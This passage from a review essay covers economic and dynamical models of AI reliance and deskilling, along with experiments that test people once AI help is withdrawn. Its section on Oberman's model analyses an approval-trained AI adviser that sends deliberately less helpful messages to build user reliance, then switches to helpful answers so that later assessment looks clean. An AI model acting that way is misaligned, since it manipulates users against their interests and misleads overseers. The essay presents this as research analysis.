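Counted from adoption, the AI is a net gain for anyone whose discount rate is above about 4.3% and a net loss for anyone with a lower rate. The result also depends on how many years the worker has left before retirement. Consider two translators who use the tool in the same way and lose skill at the same rate. Without discounting, one who retires five years after adoption gains about a quarter of a year's normal output, while one who works for another forty years loses about a fifth of a year's.

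Caosun and Aral define a worker as being in the "augmentation trap" if their lifetime welfare, counted from adoption at their own discount rate, is lower than it would have been without AI. Suppose a manager who discounts at 10% sets the translator's AI usage at an eighth. A translator who also discounts at 10% suffers a steady-state loss but is not in the trap, because at that rate the early gains outweigh the later losses. A translator who discounts at 3% is in the trap because they give the later losses more weight.

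Managers may well be less patient than workers. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work. The worker, who is planning a ten-year career, would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's policy, compared with 0.86 under the worker's own.

Workers may also value skill for reasons that don't appear in the firm's output, such as side projects, the chance of another job or the satisfaction of understanding something themselves. Caosun and Aral add a term $\omega S$ to the worker's welfare to represent this. In the translator's case, when both parties discount at 10%, AI adds 0.16 to the value of output and the lost skill lowers the translator's welfare by $0.94\omega$. The translator is therefore in the trap if $\omega$ is more than about one sixth, even though the manager is equally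 patient.

In this model, workers who set their own usage can never fall into the trap, since they could always have chosen not to use AI. But this holds because the model assumes that they foresee their loss of skill perfectly. A translator who didn't notice the decline could harm themselves in the same way without any manager.

Evidence can help settle part of the discount rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that demand for translation disappears, after which neither path produces anything. A translator who would otherwise discount at 3% should then use about 8%, and adopting AI becomes worthwhile again (12.63 against 12.50). We can try to forecast that chance, but how much a person's convenience at 30 should count against their abilities at 50 is a normative question that more data about skill won't answer. A manager's rate is an especially poor guide, because it reflects how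 long the manager will stay rather than how much the worker's later life matters.

The discount rate can have a large effect on a cost function. At a rate of 10%, a loss of skill 20 years from now counts for about 14% of the same loss today, and at 3% it counts for 55%. Anyone who reports a cost of dependence should therefore give the discount rate or the date of evaluation along with the baseline.

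A person who is worse off for having adopted AI may still do better to keep using it. Once the translator's skill has settled at 0.875, continuing to use AI is worth 9.84 at a discount rate of 10%, while giving it up and slowly rebuilding skill is worth 9.69. An assessor who compared only these two options would find the AI beneficial. To see the loss, the assessor would have to compare the translator with one who never started using AI. An assessor using a stepwise baseline misses small daily losses in a similar way.

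### What Caosun and Aral assume

Under the skill law, any use of AI lowers skill. If people could instead stay at full skill on 80% of their usual practice, the translator could give an eighth of the work to AI without losing any skill. Caosun and Aral suggest that regular unassisted practice helps, as it does for pilots who keep up their manual flying, but their equation doesn't distinguish well-chosen practice from routine work.

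They also assume that using AI never builds skill, and they acknowledge that this excludes tools that teach. Their model gives the worker only one skill, so it treats someone who loses fluency in coding but learns to design systems as having only lost skill. They also keep $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although AI systems improve and people may check AI output less carefully as they get used to it.

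Caosun and Aral compared part of the model with data. They estimated $\beta$ from how much judgement different occupations require, and the estimates separated five experiments into three in which less skilled people gained more from AI and two in which more skilled people did. This supports the distinction between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but doesn't show whether skill declines as the equation predicts.

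When $\beta$ is below 1, less skilled workers gain more from AI, so they use it more, practise less and become weaker still. Workers can therefore end up with very different levels of skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, full potential is 5, $\alpha$ is 2.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3. If workers always maximise their current output, those who start with skill below about 1.67 lose all of it, while those who start above that threshold reach their full potential. The threshold is higher when the decision-maker is more impatient, so a junior worker who starts just above their own threshold could become an expert by choosing their own usage, but lose the skill entirely under a more impatient manager's policy.

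### When reliance follows performance

People often adjust their habits to recent results without planning years ahead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who does this. The learner faces many similar tasks, delegates a share $p$ of them to AI and does the rest alone. Skill $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill on the same scale. The two equations are

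$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big],$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

In the first equation, tasks the learner does alone raise skill and delegated tasks lower it, and $\Delta$ sets the strength of that decay. In the second, the learner compares their own error with the AI's, where error is the squared shortfall from perfect performance. They delegate more when the AI does better and less when it does worse, at a speed set by $k$. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1 and slow change near either end.

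If delegation stayed fixed, skill would settle at the same level wherever it began. With $\Delta = 2$, someone who always delegated a third of the tasks would end up at a skill level of 0.5, and someone who always delegated a tenth would end up at 0.82. Once delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation.

A balance point called a saddle lies between these outcomes, and almost any small change from it sends the learner towards one or the other. At the saddle, delegation holds steady because the learner's skill equals the AI's, and skill holds steady because learning from practice cancels decay. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 2, the saddle is where the learner's skill is 0.5 and they delegate one third of the tasks.

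Two students who both start with skill 0.5 can end up with very different abilities if one starts by delegating 30% of the tasks and the other 37%. The first practises enough to improve, overtakes the AI, delegates less and keeps improving until they become an expert. The second gets slightly worse, sees the AI doing better, delegates more and eventually loses the skill.

A boundary through the saddle point divides the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. More skilled learners can generally delegate more without crossing it, while even modest delegation may be too much for a beginner. Delegating 20% could therefore be harmless for a skilled student but start a long decline in a beginner's skill.

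Better AI enlarges the low-skill region. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of 11%. The boundary never falls as the student's skill increases, so a student at 0.5 can now delegate at most 11% and still reach full skill. The student who delegated 30% would have become an expert with the weaker AI but now loses the skill.

A better AI does reduce the performance loss in the low-skill outcome. Someone who delegates everything has an error of 0.25 with the weaker AI and 0.04 with the better one, but their unassisted capacity is zero with either. Whether better AI makes dependence worse therefore depends on whether we score the work produced or what the person can do alone.

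### A penalty on delegation

Huang and Vishnoi also consider a penalty $\lambda$ that makes each delegated task seem worse to the learner by a fixed amount. The term in brackets in the second equation becomes

$$(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2 - \lambda.$$

The penalty affects the learner's choices in the same way as making the AI less skilled. Adding a penalty of 0.21 to the better AI's error of 0.04 gives 0.25, the weaker AI's error. This moves the boundary back to where it was with the weaker AI, so the student who delegates 30% again reaches full skill.

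This penalty is large enough to cancel the better AI's entire advantage for a student at 0.5, who would make errors of 0.25 alone and 0.04 with the AI. It also applies to every delegated task, regardless of how much the student would learn from doing it. Learners already on course for full skill gain nothing from the penalty in the long run, and some who delegate heavily still end up with no skill. A penalty that depended on the learner's position relative to the boundary could be much more selective, but the boundary would have to be found first.

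### The no-AI learner

Huang and Vishnoi compare a learner who delegates to AI with one who has the same starting skill but practises without it. They prove that if the first learner starts out less skilled than the AI, any advantage from delegation eventually disappears, and from then on that learner performs worse than the one who practises without AI. This holds even for learners who reach full skill, because delegation slows their progress, although their shortfall shrinks towards zero.

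The advantage may last a long time. In the model, an unaided learner who starts at 0.4 takes about seven times as long to reach a skill of 0.8 as to reach 0.5, and about 29 times as long to reach 0.95. The advantage reverses by the time this learner catches up with the AI. A short trial with a very capable AI could therefore end long before any loss in performance appeared.

But the theorem depends on unaided learners eventually reaching the best possible performance. In chess, no amount of practice would let a person overtake the best engines, so someone relying on one would always play better than someone who learned unaided. The person relying on the engine might still regret losing the capacity to play unassisted, but their performance would not have suffered.

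Other assumptions make the outcomes more extreme than they may be in reality. In the model, full delegation drives skill to zero, and no one keeps delegating a steady share of their work. The software practitioners surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues, who used AI routinely but kept checking it, don't obviously fit either outcome, though a single survey can't show where they will end up.

Huang and Vishnoi tested several changes to the model. If people learn from studying the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome improves. When this learning is as strong as the decay from disuse, skill under full delegation settles at half the AI's level instead of zero. Overestimating the AI enlarges the low-skill region. Both outcomes remained in every variant they examined, though they examined some variants only in simulations. They present their equations as a way to study general patterns, not as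 a calibrated account of how people learn.

### When an adviser fosters reliance

An AI system's choice of words might itself increase reliance. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can affect the world only by sending messages to a person. The variable $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes according to

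$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Reliance fades at rate $\delta$ each round. The message $m_t$ adds new reliance with strength $\eta(m_t)$, which may be high for flattering or engaging messages. The factor $1 - \varepsilon_t$ means that each message adds less as reliance approaches 100%. If every message had the same strength $\eta$, reliance would settle at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$.

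Oberman measures loss against what the person could have secured alone at the beginning:

$$\text{loss}_t = V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t].$$

$V^{\text{alone}}(x_0)$ is the best the person, as they were at the start, could have done without the adviser, judged by their goals at that time. $V_t$ is what they can expect from time $t$ on, judged by those same goals, given how much they rely on the adviser and what it recommends.

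In Oberman's example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but an adviser recommends the easy one. If they follow the advice 40% of the time, they average 0.6 per round, 0.4 less than they would alone. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would cause no actual loss, but the person would still be guaranteed only 0.6 per round, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. This is a numerical version of Pettit's concern about non-domination.

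The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Each round, it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The less helpful message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises reliance by at most 0.01. Reliant users question answers less and rate them more highly, so each extra 0.01 of reliance raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. To make up for the initial loss, the discount weights on the later rounds must sum to at least 10.

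With a discount factor $\gamma$ (a different quantity from Caosun and Aral's $\gamma$), all future rounds together count for $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This equals ten when $\gamma$ is about 0.909. Below that threshold, the best policy for the adviser is always to answer helpfully. Above it, fostering reliance pays. In general, the threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{b\eta + c(1-\delta)},$$

where $c$ is the approval lost by sending a message that builds reliance, and $b$ is the extra approval per unit of reliance.

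A patient adviser builds reliance early and then stops, because each message adds less reliance than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no fading, it sends 64 of these messages and stops once reliance reaches about 47%. With a factor of 0.99, it sends 229 and stops at about 90%. An assessor who looked only at its later messages would find them all helpful.

The result is sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If reliance faded by 5% per round in this example, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952. If it faded by 10%, fostering reliance would never benefit the adviser, no matter how patient the adviser was. Oberman assumes both the fading and the extra approval from reliant users rather than estimating either from data.

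Oberman's model also leaves out much ordinary use of advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose their own way around it, but the person in the model either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. In this model, reliance grows with how strongly messages encourage it, regardless of the advice's quality, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's learner responds only to quality.

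### When the initial person's ability declines

Oberman acknowledges a problem with the baseline. The model treats a person's unassisted ability as fixed, but that ability declines with disuse.

Suppose that after a few years the person in the example succeeds at the hard task alone only 80% of the time. They still follow the adviser 40% of the time, so they get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per round. Measured against their initial ability, they lose 0.52. Under a model that assumes their ability is intact, the loss would be only 0.40. An assessor who updated the baseline to their present ability of 0.80 would report a loss of 0.32, so the decline in skill would make the measured loss smaller.

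Oberman argues that this decline makes the concern stronger, because a person who stopped relying on the adviser would not immediately recover the lost ability. That is a good reason to keep the person's initial ability as one point of comparison, but it leaves out whatever they would have gone on to learn. Caosun and Aral's skill law or Huang and Vishnoi's learning equation could be used to model those changes in ability, but Oberman leaves a baseline that changes over time for future work.

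### Where the models agree and disagree

| | Caosun and Aral | Huang and Vishnoi | Oberman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes reliance | A decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill | Whether the AI outperforms the learner | How strongly messages build reliance |
| Baseline | The same worker at full potential without AI | The same learner practising without AI | What the initial person could secure alone |
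| Unassisted skill | Falls in proportion to use, and can recover | Rises to the maximum or falls to zero | Fixed by assumption |
| Effect of looking further ahead | Less AI use | None, as the learner doesn't plan | More incentive to foster reliance |

In all three models, results can look good while a loss builds up. The translator's output rises at first, the student's work improves, and the adviser's approval ratings increase. Productivity and satisfaction are therefore poor evidence that dependence is harmless. The models' agreement is not independent confirmation, though, because their authors chose equations in which reliance displaces practice or control.

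Other models with similar assumptions lead to similar conclusions. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that more AI assistance can lower productivity when skill depends on effort or the AI is unreliable, and that a population can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, present a model in which AI can either weaken or strengthen human abilities. They describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis that existing evidence doesn't establish.

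The effect of patience depends on who is patient and what they want. In Caosun and Aral's model, looking further ahead protects skill because the decision-maker cares about future output. Oberman's adviser cares about future approval, so patience makes fostering reliance more attractive. Oberman contrasts this with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, in which the consumer does the planning and heavy discounting of the future promotes addiction. Training an assistant on a year of interactions instead of a single conversation would therefore protect users only if the reward included their later abilities. If the reward were approval alone, the longer horizon could strengthen the assistant's incentive to foster reliance.

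The models also differ on how quickly skill recovers, which affects how much loss a budget should allow. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker regains half of any lost skill in 2.3 years of unaided work. In Huang and Vishnoi's, recovery from near zero is very slow, and raising skill from 0.01 to 0.5 without AI takes seven to eight times as long as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. A temporary loss of 0.1 may be acceptable where the first model is right, but much riskier where the second is.

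### What calibration would need

Researchers would have to test people repeatedly without AI to estimate how quickly their skill declines. Caosun and Aral propose randomly assigning how intensively workers in a firm use AI, then measuring their independent performance at the start and every six months. Even if their illustrative numbers were right, the translator would have lost less than 2% of their skill after six months and about 3% after a year. A study would need many participants or several years to distinguish such a small loss from none.

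Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate their model from records of repeated tasks. Researchers would record how often each person delegates, score the AI on comparable tasks, and estimate the person's skill from work done alone. Researchers would have to choose some of these unaided tasks at random, because people who keep the easy tasks for themselves and delegate the hard ones would otherwise look more skilled than they are.

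Their worked example uses invented data on one learner over four periods of 50 tasks. The learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, while the AI's skill is 0.80. The fitted model places the learner in the low-skill region. Real data would be much noisier. If the learner's error scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 from task to task, a skill estimate from 40 unaided tasks would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the change of 0.02 to 0.04 between periods in the invented data.

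Huang and Vishnoi also state that it would count against their account if a person's position relative to the boundary didn't predict later skill, if early reliance made no difference among people who began with the same skill, or if better AI didn't move the boundary as predicted.

Testing Oberman's model would require different data. Researchers could randomly vary how strongly an assistant encourages reliance and measure how often people later follow advice they would previously have rejected. They would also need to measure whether reliant users rate the same answers higher, and how much reliance remains after a break. This last measurement matters most because the incentive disappears if reliance fades quickly enough.

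Comparisons with people who don't use AI may become harder. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) simulates populations of 5,000 and relates the chance that everyone ends up using AI to the average skill of those who don't. If everyone used AI, researchers could no longer observe the no-AI baseline and would have to infer it from the model they were trying to test.

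Existing studies provide only some of these measurements. Experiments such as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) test people without AI, but are too short to show the level at which their skill will settle. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three waves of questions, and their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. These figures measure confidence rather than tested ability, so they can't be used to estimate how fast skill is lost.

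## Experiments that test people after AI help is withdrawn

Withdrawal experiments are the most direct way to measure how AI use affects how well people work without it. Researchers randomly assign some people to get AI help with a task, then remove it and compare how well both groups do alone. Because assignment is random, the group without AI provides a baseline that researchers would have to assume if they used a model instead.

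People can score lower after AI help is withdrawn for several reasons. They may have lost a skill they once had (deskilling), which researchers can detect only if they tested people at the start. They may never have gained a skill that the comparison group picked up through practice. Or they may know just as much but try less hard for a while, in which case the gap should close after a break or when more is at stake.

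Deskilling, missed learning and a temporary drop in effort call for different costs. Comparing people with their own starting state can detect skills they lost, but not skills they failed to gain. A temporary drop in effort deserves a small cost that expires, unless the drop becomes a habit. The same person can be exposed to more than one of these effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* treats "still learning" as a fact about a person in a particular domain, so an experienced professional counts as a learner when they pick up an unfamiliar tool.

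### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a secondary school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had either an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guided tutor based on the same model. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer.

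The comparison group scored 28% on the practice problems. The unrestricted chatbot raised this by 14 percentage points (48%), and the tutor raised it by 36 points (127%). On the exam, the comparison group averaged 32%. Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored about 5 points (17%) lower, and those who had used the tutor scored within half a point of the comparison group.

The tutor therefore prevented the loss but produced no measurable extra learning, despite more than doubling practice scores. A company that judged the tutor by those scores would greatly overestimate how much it taught. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

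Students seem to have copied the unrestricted chatbot's answers without absorbing its reasoning, right or wrong. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so Bastani and colleagues tested whether it had taught students wrong methods by matching each exam question to a similar practice problem. The chatbot's logical errors lowered scores on the practice problems but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. A more accurate chatbot would have improved students' practice scores, but might not have helped them learn.

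The students seem to have missed a chance to gain skill rather than lost skill they already had. The exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try, and nothing suggests that they knew less at the end of a session than at the beginning. The reason the tutor did better is less certain because, unlike the unrestricted chatbot, it both gave hints and had the correct solutions. The analysis of errors suggests that the hints mattered more.

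### Giving up sooner

Effort more plausibly explains some of the results in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

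This first gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the AI was available. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that later disappeared, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the comparison group 89%.

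The figures give a rough estimate of how much skipping contributed to the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and solved about 79% of those they attempted. If they had skipped 7%, like the comparison group, and done equally well on the extra problems, they would have solved about 73% overall, closing about two fifths of the gap. The same calculation gives a similar share in the other two experiments. People probably skip the problems they find hardest, so the true share may be smaller. But people can also make half-hearted attempts without skipping, which this estimate doesn't capture.

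Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and the researchers told them there was no penalty for mistakes. Skipping is therefore a good measure of willingness to persist, but the final scores may understate what people could do if they had to. The fraction results probably reflect both missed practice and reduced effort. For reading, which had only five practice questions, reduced effort seems the more likely explanation.

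### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Shen and Tamkin's experiment on the Trio library is a clearer case of skill not gained, because none of the developers had used Trio before. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points is much bigger than the 17% fall in Bastani and colleagues' exam scores, which was a drop of about 5 points from an average of 32.

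Shen and Tamkin sorted the developers who had AI into six groups by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
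| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Developers who spent more time and asked more questions did not necessarily learn more. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their work took the longest and scored worst. Developers who copied the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. Those who asked only about concepts had to fix many errors themselves, and they did nearly as well as the average for developers without AI.

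Those errors may explain much of the difference between the main groups. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several operations at once, and developers had to learn the concept to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions.

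Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. Real deadlines can have the same effect, but a developer who expected to use Trio for years might have behaved differently.

Another comparison makes it less likely that such gaps are just a passing drop in effort. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who completed an assignment with AI scored 41% on a quiz about its content, against 53% for those without AI. The gap was the same 48 hours later, when a short-lived loss of motivation should have faded. By then, 12 of the 29 students in the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. But remembering one's own code is different from being able to write new code, so the quiz does not establish how much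 programming skill the AI group missed out on.

### Experiments that found no loss

Access to an ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use AI. These students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%, on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. When everyone returned about a week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points. The AI group's new essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

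Some of the immediate advantage may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of it. The results a week later are harder to explain by cheating.

The task may explain why these students gained from using AI while the Turkish students lost. Contractor and Reyes's students needed to understand an unfamiliar topic, and they asked AI to explain concepts more often than to draft text. The time limit also gave them little reason to finish early, and both groups spent about the same time learning. Contractor and Reyes therefore describe the result as a gain in learning per unit of time. Students who use AI at home to finish early could still learn less overall.

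In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. The researchers then removed the assistant and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. This is good evidence that they had understood the case. But the follow-up covered only that case, so it doesn't show whether they would have solved a new one better or worse.

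In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's scores in a game while it was available but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. People who had used AI still rated their success in those later rounds more highly than the comparison group rated theirs.

Converting the results to standard deviations, which measure how far a typical person's score is from the average, makes them easier to compare:

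| Experiment | When people took the test | Difference from the group without AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted chatbot | Same session | −0.19 | Skill not gained |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same session | −0.01 | No detectable loss |
| Grace Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Same session | −0.20 | Missed practice and less effort |
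| Grace Liu and colleagues, reading | Same session | −0.42 | Mainly less effort |
| Shen and Tamkin | Same session | −0.74 | Skill not gained |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session | +0.27 | Better learning |
| Contractor and Reyes | About a week later | +0.27 | Better learning |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | Same session | +0.17 | Better understanding of the case |

None of these experiments shows that anyone lost a skill. In Grace Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who used the AI mainly for answers solved a smaller share of the final problems than of the initial ones, but the final problems were harder. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is also unlikely to erase arithmetic that people learned at school. A score that compared people only with their own starting ability would therefore miss most of the harm that withdrawal experiments have found.

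Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and reported an average effect on learning of +0.18 standard deviations. That average includes tutors designed for teaching, so it is weak evidence about the effects of unrestricted chatbots. Learning tended to fall in settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner and to rise where it acted more like a coach.

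### Answers, hints and the time before asking

In Grace Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. This difference suggests that a cost function should depend on whether the AI replaces the part of the task that people learn from.

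But people chose how to use the AI, so the results may reflect differences between the people more than effects of the help. Another 37 participants had access to the AI and said they never used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had any help. The two groups practised in much the same way, so the people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups' scores on the initial test did not differ significantly, but the test had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

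The same caution applies to Shen and Tamkin's six groups and to Contractor and Reyes's finding that students who had AI do the work wrote better essays while using it, but not when they wrote without it a week later. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for guidance because they assigned the type of chatbot at random.

How often people ask for help may matter less than how long they work alone first. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, each request revealed the correct position of one object in a logic puzzle. Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests was not associated with improvement. A cost per request would therefore put a larger penalty on someone who struggles with a problem and then asks three questions than on someone who immediately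 asks for the answer.

Wu and colleagues also randomly varied how many points participants lost each time they asked for help. Those who lost 0.1 points per request asked about twice as often as those who lost 0.18, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. In the final test, the 0.1-point group was as accurate as the others but took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for those without AI. Help that is always one click away may encourage people to ask before they have tried, even when asking is optional.

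In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two briefs with AI. For the first brief, half of them used an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the other group, and did so again on the second task, after the researchers had removed the prompts. The study also found evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful than the other group did, so many users might reject the more beneficial interface if given the choice.

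Choice may work differently in emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial in which people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to the paper's full title, such support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. Assigned use could therefore change whom people turn to without giving them the benefits of chosen use. The trial did not withdraw the AI and test how people coped, so it cannot show whether they became less able to manage without it.

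### The calculator objection

Withdrawal experiments assume that what people can do without AI matters. That is reasonable for a student who will take an exam without it, but few people would judge an accountant by their ability to do long division by hand. One objection is that if someone will always have AI, losing the ability to work without it is no more worrying than losing mental arithmetic to calculators.

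In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students scored about 14 points higher with an unrestricted chatbot, and about 5 points lower after losing it, than students who never had it. On these figures, a student who could use the chatbot for more than about 28% of future problems would score higher on average than one who never used it. That comparison can make unrestricted AI look worthwhile, but it leaves out the student who practises alone and gets the chatbot later, who avoids the 5-point loss and still has the tool.

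A better measure would compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, once both have the same access to AI. If they have it for a share $q$ of their future tasks, the expected loss per task is

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{alone}} + q\,L_{\text{with AI}}.$$

A withdrawal experiment measures $L_{\text{alone}}$, which is how much worse the people who learned with AI do when nobody has it. $L_{\text{with AI}}$ is how much worse they do when everybody has it. For long division, $q$ is close to 1 and someone with a calculator hardly needs the skill, so both terms are small.

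Outages are a reason to care about the first term. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails. For most tasks, though, a rare outage means only a delay, such as a student waiting an hour for the chatbot to come back. The argument is strongest where someone has to act immediately and a mistake could be dangerous.

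Someone who oversees AI-written code still has access to the AI, but may need to understand the code to notice what is wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin included debugging questions in their quiz for this reason. Their results suggest that learning with AI could make people worse at supervising it. They did not test this directly, since the developers in their study took the quiz without AI and did not review an AI's work.

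Bastani and colleagues, like Ibrahim and colleagues, reply that chatbots are less reliable than calculators and affect far more skills. The reliability argument was stronger when GPT-4 got half of the practice problems wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students have less need to catch them. Breadth remains a problem, because someone who delegates many kinds of reasoning may have few skills left for judging any of the answers.

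Some skills also matter because others build on them. Grace Liu and colleagues accept that people can delegate fractions to a calculator, but argue that a student who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason to protect basic skills in children, but Liu and colleagues' experiments tested adults, and on more fractions rather than algebra. Bastani and colleagues' exam questions also closely matched the practice problems. To test the argument directly, an experiment would have to measure how well people learn or do something new that depends on the skill.

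In their second task, Kewenig and colleagues removed the thinking prompts but left the AI in place, then measured the quality of the work people produced with it. Researchers could use a similar test for people who will keep using AI. When scoring costs for a professional who always has the tool, such a test would be more relevant than an exam taken without it, though a student may need both.

### From minutes to years

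Grace Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect they measured would build up or fade with regular use, or even whether it would last a few hours. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions in a year would therefore be a mistake. In their second experiment, a 15-minute session lowered people's scores by 6 points. If every session lowered scores by another 6 points, someone who used AI daily would go from solving 77% of fraction problems to solving none in less than two weeks.

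They suggest how dependence might build up. If AI makes people expect every task to take seconds, unaided work will feel harder, so they will delegate more. People who never work through a difficult problem may also not find out that they can. But a person could equally get used to switching between assisted and unassisted work. A single session can't show which of these happens.

The programming students' results suggest that missed learning is more likely to last than reduced effort. But a student who learned less in one lesson may catch up when revising. Whether small losses add up depends on how often the AI replaces practice and whether the person gets another chance to learn.

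*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy on new items immediately after AI use declined over time. Their accuracy before each session's AI help did not detectably improve. This is some evidence that the effect just after withdrawal can grow, but it doesn't establish that people lost an ability they had at the start.

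*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that differed in how easily students could use AI on them, and also compares supervised and unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so other changes over those years could have contributed. But students on the platform could stop working as soon as they had an answer, which Contractor and Reyes's students had little reason to do.

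For now, short experiments are better suited to comparing types of help than to setting a budget for a year of use. Bastani and colleagues' results are a reason to assign a higher cost to full answers during practice than to hints, but they don't show how many answers a student can get before the loss becomes serious.

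## Studies of professionals and the deskilling debate

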